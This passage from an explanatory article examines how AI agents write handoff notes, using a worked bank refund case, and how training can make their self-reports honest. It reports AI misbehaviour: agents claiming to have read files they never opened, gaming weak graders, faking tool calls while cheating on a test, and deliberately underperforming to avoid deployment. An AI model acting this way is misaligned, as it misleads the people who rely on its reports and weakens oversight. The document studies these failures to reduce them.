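Newer models have a related problem. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested agents that search for sources and write reports with citations. Unlike in the earlier experiment, each report drew on many documents. For every main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and contradictions. A language model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the combined evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The researchers treat a score of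 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Advice to prefer one company's models can therefore go out of date quickly. The rates may also be too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

The agents often had not read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. The researchers then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

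| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Suppose the bank's rules allow refunds of duplicates below £500 without approval if the reference numbers match. An agent could shorten this to "Duplicates below £500 need no approval". That looks like a rule, but it omits the condition that would make an employee check the references. The experiment suggests giving the agent the full text of the rule while it writes and telling it to keep the conditions. Even then, some overly broad claims will reach the receiver.

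### Links to the evidence

Links let the receiver check a claim without searching for the source, and they can help people tell good advice from bad. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that at least one citation supported it, compared with 65.8% when they judged that none did.

But convincing links also make wrong answers harder to resist. The table covers the decisions where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

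| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions for which a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. Still, these physicians looked at the evidence and often came away more convinced of a wrong answer.

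At the bank, a link to the card statement could make the supposed duplicate more convincing in the same way. The note should link to evidence that distinguishes a duplicate from two bookings, such as the booking references. If the agent has none, the note should read "no evidence found that rules out two bookings" instead of linking to the statement as proof.

### A first judgement before the note

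A receiver who forms an opinion before seeing the agent's can compare the two. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all physicians answered before they saw the AI's answer, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after wrong advice. They might have abandoned more if they had seen the advice first, but the study had no such group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Diagnoses improved in both cases compared with conventional resources, so the case for judging first is not settled.

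The bank's software could initially hide only the agent's inference and any recommendation. The rest of the note should stay visible because the employee needs to know immediately about the frozen card and the missing approval. The software would show the two charges with the question "One booking or two?" and reveal the agent's view after the employee answers.

The answers would also let the bank measure how strongly the note pulls people. One measure is the *weight of advice*:

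weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an employee first puts the chance of a duplicate at 40%, then sees the agent's estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the employee ignored the note, and 1 means they adopted its estimate.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this pull in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Overall performance improved with the AI, but experts abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

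### Read-back and tests of understanding

Hospital doctors overestimated how much their colleagues had understood, and an agent that has left the conversation cannot check what the receiver understood. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* found no sign that handoff products test the receiver's understanding. It proposes a test in which the receiving team explains what it is taking on, applies the relevant knowledge and identifies open questions. Someone then resolves the gaps and updates the records. Passing the test does not in itself give the team authority over the case.

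For the bank, this suggests asking the receiver to use the information as well as repeat it. "What will you do if the fraud team has not replied by 6 p.m.?" tests understanding better than "Please summarise the case", because an employee can copy a summary from the note. The paper warns that even a successful read-back does not prove full understanding and that records of individual competence can become intrusive. Its evaluation consists of two hypothetical cases, so it does not measure how many errors the test would prevent.

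A read-back can confirm that the receiver understood the note, but not that the note is right. An employee could restate Note A perfectly and still pay a refund that nobody approved. Software should therefore compare the read-back with the case record instead of the note. The employee can also read the case back to the customer: "You travel tomorrow and have no other card. Is that right?" The customer can correct either fact immediately without retelling the story, but can't confirm whether the fraud team has approved the refund.

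### A list of unchecked items

The "Not checked" field shows the receiver what was omitted, but the agent should not decide alone what goes in it, because if it forgets to do a check, it may also forget to list it. The bank can write a short list of questions for each type of case. For a disputed charge, the questions might be whether anyone has compared the references, contacted the merchant, and obtained approval. Software can fill in each answer from the records and enter "unknown" where there is no record.

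The evidence for listing unchecked items in the note is indirect. Language models stopped choosing forbidden actions when the notes they received explicitly prohibited them, but nobody has shown that a list of unchecked items has the same effect on people. The list could also backfire if the receiver assumes it is complete, because it would omit any check the bank never thought of, such as asking whether somebody had phoned the customer for their card number.

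### Random audits against the full trajectory

An audit compares the note with everything the agent did. It usually comes too late to help the customer concerned, but it can reveal errors that no receiver noticed and that a review of complaints would miss.

The auditor should read the trajectory first and write down what a receiver would need, then open the note. Otherwise the note will influence what the auditor looks for too. One auditor will probably miss something. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document found only 50.4% of omissions. If two auditors each found half independently, together they would find about three quarters.

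The more notes the bank audits, the more likely it is to find rare problems. If 5% of notes contain a serious error that auditors would recognise, the chance that 100 random notes include none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the rate is 1%, the chance is about 37%.

Software can check every note, but it misses many omissions. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, the more sensitive of two automated methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission on a benchmark and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 1,000 notes contain an omission and the method works as well on them. It would flag 37 of the flawed notes and 56 clean ones. The other 63 flawed notes would pass, so the bank would still have to audit some unflagged notes. In the study, the thresholds also did not carry over to notes from real products, so a bank would have to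 set its own.

### When the receiver has no time

One objection is that employees with a queue of waiting customers will skip every added step, and the evidence partly supports it. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images. Under time pressure, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

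The bank can compare the time each step takes with the number of errors it would have to prevent to justify that time. The times below are estimates for the invented bank. The comparison assumes an employee's time costs £30 an hour and a wrong action costs £200.

| Step | Time | Cost | Wrong actions it must prevent per 10,000 cases to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a list of unchecked items | 5 seconds | 4p | 2 |
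| Open one link | 15 seconds | 13p | 6 |
| Type a read-back to the customer | 25 seconds | 21p | 10 |
| Make a first judgement | 30 seconds | 25p | 13 |
| Audit one case in 50 for 15 minutes | 18 seconds on average | 15p | 8 |

Each of these steps can be worthwhile even if it prevents few errors, although the figures leave out the customer's waiting time. Staff who have to close a set number of chats per hour still have a reason to skip the steps. The bank therefore needs to allow for the extra time in its targets, and it can reserve the slower steps for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

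The most important checks can be built into the action. The payment system can block a refund above £500 until the fraud team records its approval, whether or not the employee has read the note. The refund form can also require a booking reference for each charge, so the employee has to get the references from the hotel. A hurried employee could still type the same reference twice, which would make two separate bookings look like a duplicate charge, so auditors should compare some entries with the hotel's records.

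## Training models to report their own work accurately

Checks by the receiver take time in every case and catch only some of the errors. Training the model to write more accurate notes would leave fewer errors to catch. A bank rarely trains a model from scratch, but it can train an existing one further on its own cases, or ask the supplier how it trained and tested the model.

### How training can teach concealment

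Developers train agents largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the bank's agent trains with a grader that reads only the final note and awards a point if the case looks resolved. "I have confirmed that one charge is a duplicate" earns the point whether or not the agent has seen any reference numbers, while "I could not confirm it" earns nothing. Because getting the numbers takes extra work, training favours making the claim without them.

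A grader that checks the outcome removes the reward for a false claim, but it doesn't reward honesty. In the customer-service tests Advani analysed, an agent that failed got the same score whether it admitted the failure or told the customer the refund had gone through.

Under such a reward, how often a model admits failure can depend on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small model to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 separate times with a reward for solving puzzles and none for admitting failure, varying only random details such as the order of the puzzles. The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In a further test, tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers were alone enough to move that share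 between 19% and 85%. Smaller experiments with two other model families showed a smaller spread, but a bank still can't assume that an updated model is as honest as the last one just because it is equally capable.

Scoring only for right answers also encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 5% sure gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know". Most benchmarks work this way, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh them. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, a model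 would gain from guessing only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents claim to have read files they never opened, and they suggest two ways training could have caused this. Graders that could not see the agents' work may have preferred confident reports. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. Showing graders a record of the agents' actions would help with the first problem, but not with tasks on which no agent ever skips a step. Developers would also need to include long, tedious tasks where agents might skip steps.

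Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, though they note that OpenAI has blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a clear case of this effect in a project called Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to predict what software tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

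In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt calls the resulting behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*. Greenblatt worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. The models tended to skip the parts that were hardest to do and to check, and often did not mention this in their reports. But when Greenblatt asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. This is one researcher's experience with models that have since been superseded, but it suggests that a model may leave a gap out of its report even when it can identify the gap if asked.

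A model may also adjust its honesty to what it believes graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. For others, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

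| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Released models also go through safety training, so these rates don't describe them. But the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on, which suggests that ordinary training can make honesty depend more on the expected reward.

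### Three ways to score a report

Developers can instead reward accurate reporting directly, in at least three ways.

| What the grader scores | What it compares this with | How the model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the note | The trajectory | Make few claims, or only vague ones |
| The confidence stated for a claim | Whether the claim proves true | State only what is easy to know |
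| A separate report on the agent's own conduct | The instructions and the agent's answer | Admit small faults and leave out serious ones |

### Checking each claim against the trajectory

A grader that can read the trajectory can check each claim against it. If the agent writes that it froze the card, the grader searches for the tool call and its result. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of the work that preceded it, and a guide to common kinds of unfaithful claim. The model picks out the claims, compares them with the record and gives evidence for each verdict. On 419 real coding reports, FaithDetector scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 percentage points lower.

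Yang and colleagues did not use FaithDetector as a reward. A grader scores a model repeatedly during training, so the model can find weaknesses in the grader that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. The model could also falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Graders therefore need logs that the agent can't alter.

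A model can more easily satisfy a claim-checker by claiming less. Suppose that each statement in a note has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, and that the grader rejects any note with a false statement. A note with one statement passes 95% of the time, while a note with nine passes only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Training on this reward would produce short notes, and also vague ones, because no record can disprove "I looked into the charges". A claim-checker would also miss omissions, such as Grok-4.6 not mentioning the files it hadn't read.

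To counter this, the grader can also compare the note with a list of required facts. For the bank case, the list would contain the six facts the receiver needs. The table shows scores for a single-sentence note, the fluent but misleading Note A, and the structured Note B.

| Note | Share of claims that are true | Share of required facts included | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The statement shows two charges of £640." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
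| Note A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Note B | All | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claim-checking alone gives the single sentence full marks, the same as Note B. Averaging the two shares still gives the single sentence more than half marks. Multiplying them works better because a note then scores well only if it is both true and complete.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a reward for a related task, in which a model reviews a failed trajectory and marks each step as correct or incorrect. One part of the reward multiplies the share of correct steps that the model marks as correct by the share of mistakes it catches. A model that gives every step the same mark therefore earns nothing from this part.

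However, a model that hasn't yet caught any mistakes always scores zero, so its scores don't show which attempt was closest. The researchers therefore base 30% of the reward on whether the model correctly judges the trajectory as a whole. The bank could similarly give partial credit for mentioning the missing approval, even if the rest of the note is poor.

Someone still has to write the list of required facts. The bank could draw it from the case record and its standard questions for each type of case, but the list would still miss unusual facts. The product also does not penalise length. A note with 60 true statements, including the six required facts, would earn full marks but leave the receiver to search for those six, so the bank would need a length limit. If readers are available, a reward based on their decisions could avoid both problems.

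### How much an admission should earn

Some statements are harder to check than others. The grader can check the agent's statement "Nobody has contacted the hotel" by searching the call log, but it can't confirm "Nothing else needs checking".

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the same imbalance in code review. A model reads a short program and either calls it correct or calls it faulty and gives an input on which it fails. A test can confirm that the program fails on that input, but no number of tests can prove a program correct, so the experiments reward a verdict of "correct" without checking it.

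Let *b* be the reward for "correct", *r* the reward for a valid failing input, and *p* the share of the model's proposed inputs that are valid. On a faulty program, the false verdict "correct" always earns *b*, and looking for the fault earns *pr* on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

*pr* > *b*, or equivalently *pr*/*b* > 1.

The researchers tested this with small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as the model giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when that verdict was correct. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at finding faults before it stopped trying. Runs just above 1 often became less honest before they recovered, and on code honesty fell almost to zero, so a developer who stopped such a run early would have abandoned a reward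 that works.

Rewarding admissions too heavily also causes problems. At a ratio of 3, both code models labelled about half of the correct programs as faulty, but at a ratio of 2 they correctly labelled such programs about as often as before training.

Suppose the bank gives its agent a reward of 0.5 for writing "Nothing else needs checking" and 1 for naming a real gap. If 40% of the gaps the agent names are real, the ratio of the expected reward for naming a gap to the reward for reporting none is 0.4 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the agent will probably learn to report no gaps. Doubling the reward for a real gap raises the ratio to 1.6. Doubling it again raises the ratio to 3.2, and the agent may then start to hedge everything and invent gaps. The exact limits would differ for a larger model writing notes, so the bank would have to test its agent on cases with no gaps and count the false alarms.

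The reward also works only if the agent still admits gaps occasionally. In code experiments by Feng and colleagues, a direct reward increased admissions of failure while the model still made some, but did not bring them back once they had disappeared.

As an alternative, the researchers tried to preserve the model's initial honesty by penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour on tasks it failed. Across 19 pairs of runs with a medium-sized model, the penalty reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silence about the failure from 21% to 2%. The results also varied much less from run to run. With the smaller model, the penalty reduced the variation too, but the model solved fewer puzzles and did not admit failure more often on average.

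### Scoring the stated confidence

Many statements in a note are neither clearly supported nor clearly false. For these, the grader can score the agent's stated probability with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result:

Brier score = (*q* − *a*)²

Here *q* is the stated probability, and *a* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better.

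The bank agent's inference that one charge is a duplicate is 60% likely to be right. If the agent states 95%, its penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 when the charge is a duplicate and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it isn't. On average, that comes to

0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625.

If the agent states 60%, the average penalty is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

More generally, an agent that states *q* when the true probability is *p* has an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* when honesty gives the best average score.

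On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

A model that states its true probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest probability.

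This fails with some proper scoring rules. With the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit, the same 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

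| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy by almost nothing and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. A right answer also scored higher than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training. On the other question sets, the average calibration error was 21 points, about half that of the untrained model but still large.

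A bank that can't retrain its agent could train a second model to estimate the agent's chance of being right. In the same experiments, this approach reduced the error to 7 points on similar questions and 24 on the other sets. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the calibration reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

The researchers chose the questions in these experiments, but an agent writing a note chooses which statements to make, so it could earn a perfect Brier score by writing "The card is frozen (100%)" and not mentioning the duplicate charge. To prevent this, the bank would have to make the agent give probabilities for the same questions in every case of a given type, such as "Is one of the charges a duplicate?", and later find out the correct answers.

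The score also does little to discourage hedging on doubtful questions. An agent that states 50% for everything gets a penalty of 0.25 each time. For the supposed duplicate, that is only 0.01 worse than the average penalty for an honest 60%. For a statement that is 95% likely to be true, an honest agent's average penalty would be about 0.05, so hedging would add about 0.20. The training cases should therefore include many that an agent can settle with a little work.

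### Rewarding a separate honest report

An agent's note has to be clear, polite and useful as well as honest, and these aims can conflict in a single reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, it is told to write a *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

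OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests that tempt models to misbehave. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. But the model's confessions became more honest during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

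Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the odds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. A dishonest confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check this. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward than a dishonest one.

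The argument is convincing when the model can identify something specific it did. It is weaker when the fault is subtle, because the confession "I followed every instruction" may be as hard for a grader to verify as the original work. That confession is like the verdict "correct" in the code experiments, and a grader that often accepts it unchecked rewards the model for giving it.

Barak and colleagues also found that when the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. On one test, the confessions seemed to get worse after training. The researchers had told the model that it would not go into use if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Its confessions often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason for them. The bank's agent would be doing the same if it admitted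 that nobody had called the hotel but not that it had skipped the call to close the case sooner.

A confession helps the receiver only if they see it, so the bank's software could copy admissions into the "Not checked" field of the note, where they would correct a misleading sentence elsewhere. But if the bank then scored the agent lower for notes with many admissions, it would bring back the conflict that confessions are meant to avoid.

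### Errors the model does not know about

Honesty training can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused by unclear instructions or unaware of its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that confessions can miss problems nobody thought to ask about, because their structure is fixed. For example, an agent might truthfully confirm that it followed the refund rules but never mention that it had read an outdated version of them.

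Better information from the tools can prevent some of these errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools stop working. Agents that received a clear message about the failure reported it honestly. Most invented results came from agents that had no sign the tool had failed. Adding one sentence of instructions, which gave agents a way to report such a failure, cut dishonest reports roughly tenfold. If the bank's search for reference numbers times out, the software should return "search failed" instead of an empty list, which the agent could take to mean that no numbers exist.

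### Whether honesty carries over to new tasks

Training can also make a model honest only in situations like those it was trained on. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. They tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. When these models left files unread in a review, 48.4% of their reports claimed the review was complete and 93.6% were misleading in some way.

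This does not show that the training failed, because nobody tested the same models without it. The file reviews were also tedious rather than impossible, and a model may have learned to report that a task can't be done without learning to report that it stopped early.

Smyth and colleagues also cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chats, but not in tests where the model worked as an agent. The experiment with o3 suggests one possible reason. If a model follows what it expects graders to reward, honesty training may mainly teach it where graders reward honesty. A bank that trains its agent on refund cases should therefore test it on lost cards and fraud reports too.

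### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish safety reports, called *system cards*, with many new models, and some of the 2026 figures are encouraging. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Neither source shows how much of the improvement came from honesty training, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

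The results also depend heavily on the test. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs. It admitted the gap in 13 of them, claimed to have read everything in 39, and did not mention the gap in one. Its reports were misleading in 75% of the incomplete reviews, compared with 4.6% in Anthropic's own test. The two tests measured different things, because Anthropic's figure covers summaries of code and the 75% covers only reviews that were incomplete. A bank that relied on Anthropic's figure could badly underestimate how often the agent would hide a skipped step.

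Honesty does not always improve from one model to the next, either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. In some situations, it more often follows an operator's standing instructions to assert something it knows is false. Companies often write such instructions with customers in mind. If the bank tells its agent to reassure customers that their refunds are on the way, the agent may repeat this in its note to the receiver.

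## Training models on the decisions their readers make

Developers can score a handoff note by how well its reader decides after reading it, instead of checking it against a list of required facts. If the note leaves out something the reader needed, the decision gets worse and the score falls, even if nobody had listed that fact.

### The training loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The agent writes a note about a case whose true answer the bank knows.
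2. A reader who sees only the note makes a decision, or forecasts how likely each answer is.
3. Software compares the decision or forecast with the truth and calculates a score.
4. Training makes notes with high scores more likely.

The reader is usually another language model, because training needs thousands of decisions.

Suppose the fraud team has already approved the £640 refund, so the receiver is allowed to pay it. The agent's inference that the charge was a duplicate is 60% likely to be right. Refunding the charge costs the bank £640 if it was not a duplicate and nothing extra if it was, because the bank would owe the customer that money anyway. Asking the hotel for the booking references first costs £10 and shows whether the charge was a duplicate.

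| Note | What the reader does | Loss if duplicate | Loss if two bookings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed" | Refunds at once | £0 | £640 | £256 |
| "60% likely, references not seen" | Checks first | £10 | £10 | £10 |

If the reward is the negative of the loss, the honest note scores −10 on average and the false one −256. Hedging doesn't always score better, though. If the agent had seen matching references and was 99.5% sure, an immediate refund would lose only £3.20 on average, so a note that made the reader check would score worse.

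A single case can still reward the wrong note. The charge really is a duplicate six times in ten, and writing "confirmed" then comes out £10 ahead of the honest note. The honest note's advantage becomes clear only over many cases.

This decision also can't teach the agent to write 60% instead of 95%. A reader who trusts the note will check whenever the stated probability is below 98.4% (1 − 10/640), so both numbers lead to the same check. The bank can fix this by varying the stakes. Suppose the cost of checking varies evenly between £0 and £640 across the training cases. If the true probability is *p* and the note gives *q*, the reader's average loss is

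320(1 − *q*)² + 640*q*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the cost of the checks and the second is the cost of wrong refunds. The total is lowest when *q* = *p*, and any other value of *q* adds 320(*q* − *p*)². Writing 95% instead of 60% would cost an extra £39.20 per case. This penalty has the same form as the Brier score's, but it comes from what the reader does with the number.

### Calibrating the reader instead of the writer

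In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. Ideally they would have scored readers' real decisions, but they used trivia questions because it is hard to trace what someone learned from a text through to the consequences of a later choice.

Software turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. To teach the model to express doubt at all, the researchers had it write many paragraphs for the same request. Another model merged these into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The researchers then trained the first model on the merged paragraphs.

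The writer was then trained with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the writer's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right one. If the reader gives the right answer 60%, the reward is −0.51, and at 10% it is −2.30. Deliberately wrong answers, the loophole that made this rule unsuitable for Damani and colleagues, get a low reward here because they lead the reader to assign little probability to the right answer.

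The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text than from the text of a version trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. When the model wrote biographies, a task it had not trained on, its claims were also more often correct. The researchers attribute part of this improvement to the claims being less precise. A bank using this method would therefore need questions that a vague note can't answer.

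Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use a simpler decision, in which a listener accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Software then removed the answer itself from each response, so the listener model had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. The researchers ranked the results:

- best: the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one
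- worse: the listener rejects a right answer
- worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer

The speaker was then trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Before training, the listener's confidence was higher for a right answer from Mistral-7B than for a wrong one 54% of the time. Training the speaker only to be correct raised this to 58%, and training it with the listener raised it to 74%.

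Five people then judged answers from the original model and the trained one. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. Five people are too few to show how a whole workforce would react, but the result suggests that training with a simulated listener can help real listeners.

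The speaker learned to hedge or give no answer when it was unsure, and to sound more authoritative when it was sure. It was sometimes rude, as when it justified placing the attack on Pearl Harbor in December with "Duh." An authoritative tone helps the reader only if the model's certainty is justified.

### What later work adds for agents and long reports

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, apply the idea to an agent's notes to itself. Their agent plays a text-based cooking game where it must find ingredients and follow a recipe. After every step, a writer model rewrites a note of at most 128 tokens. A reader model then chooses the next action using only the note and what is currently visible, so any earlier information the writer drops is lost.

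With a note of about 47 tokens built from the game's true facts, the reader won nearly every game. With an ordinary summary it won 3.3% of the test games, so lack of space did not explain the low score. Shen and Li then had the writer propose several notes at a time and trained it to prefer the ones that led the reader to better choices. With the trained writer's notes, the reader won 10.4%. A second reader model, not used in the training, also did better with these notes (5.6% compared with 2.2%), so the writer had not merely learned a code that one reader understood.

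The improvement shrank the longer the agent had to keep a fact, and with 40 extra steps the trained writer won only 1.9% of games. Keeping the recipe in one note helps only if every later rewrite keeps it too, so the training signal gave little credit for keeping it. A hand-written rule naming the kinds of facts to keep led to wins in 14.4% of games when the facts were needed soon, more than the trained writer achieved. The bank therefore has a reason to keep the "Blockers" field even if it also trains the agent.

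Shen and Li also found that the score has to account for how the note will be used. The score hardly predicted who won when they treated the note as final, but its correlation with the result rose to 0.48 when they let the writer take the note through its usual rewrites before scoring it. If employees at the bank normally shorten the agent's note before forwarding it to the fraud team, the training score should be based on the decision the fraud team makes from the shortened version.

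Some developers still score the text itself when training models to write long reports. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) uses scores for overall quality. *Thomson* (2026) is closer to a handoff because it includes a score for how well a model condenses a tool's raw output for the next agent, but a grader applies fixed criteria instead of observing what that agent does. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) explains part of why long reports are hard to score. A report can succeed on evidence and fail on contradictions or calibration, so a single reliable check rarely exists. A handoff note is easier to score because the receiver usually faces only a few decisions.

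Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its wording afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes software that adjusts the model's confidence and then rewrites the answer with a suitable hedge from a list. This could make "probably" mean the same thing in every note, but it can't add facts that are missing from the note.

### When the reward is approval

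The loop depends on comparing the reader's decision with the truth. If the agent is rewarded when the reader agrees with it, it gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right.

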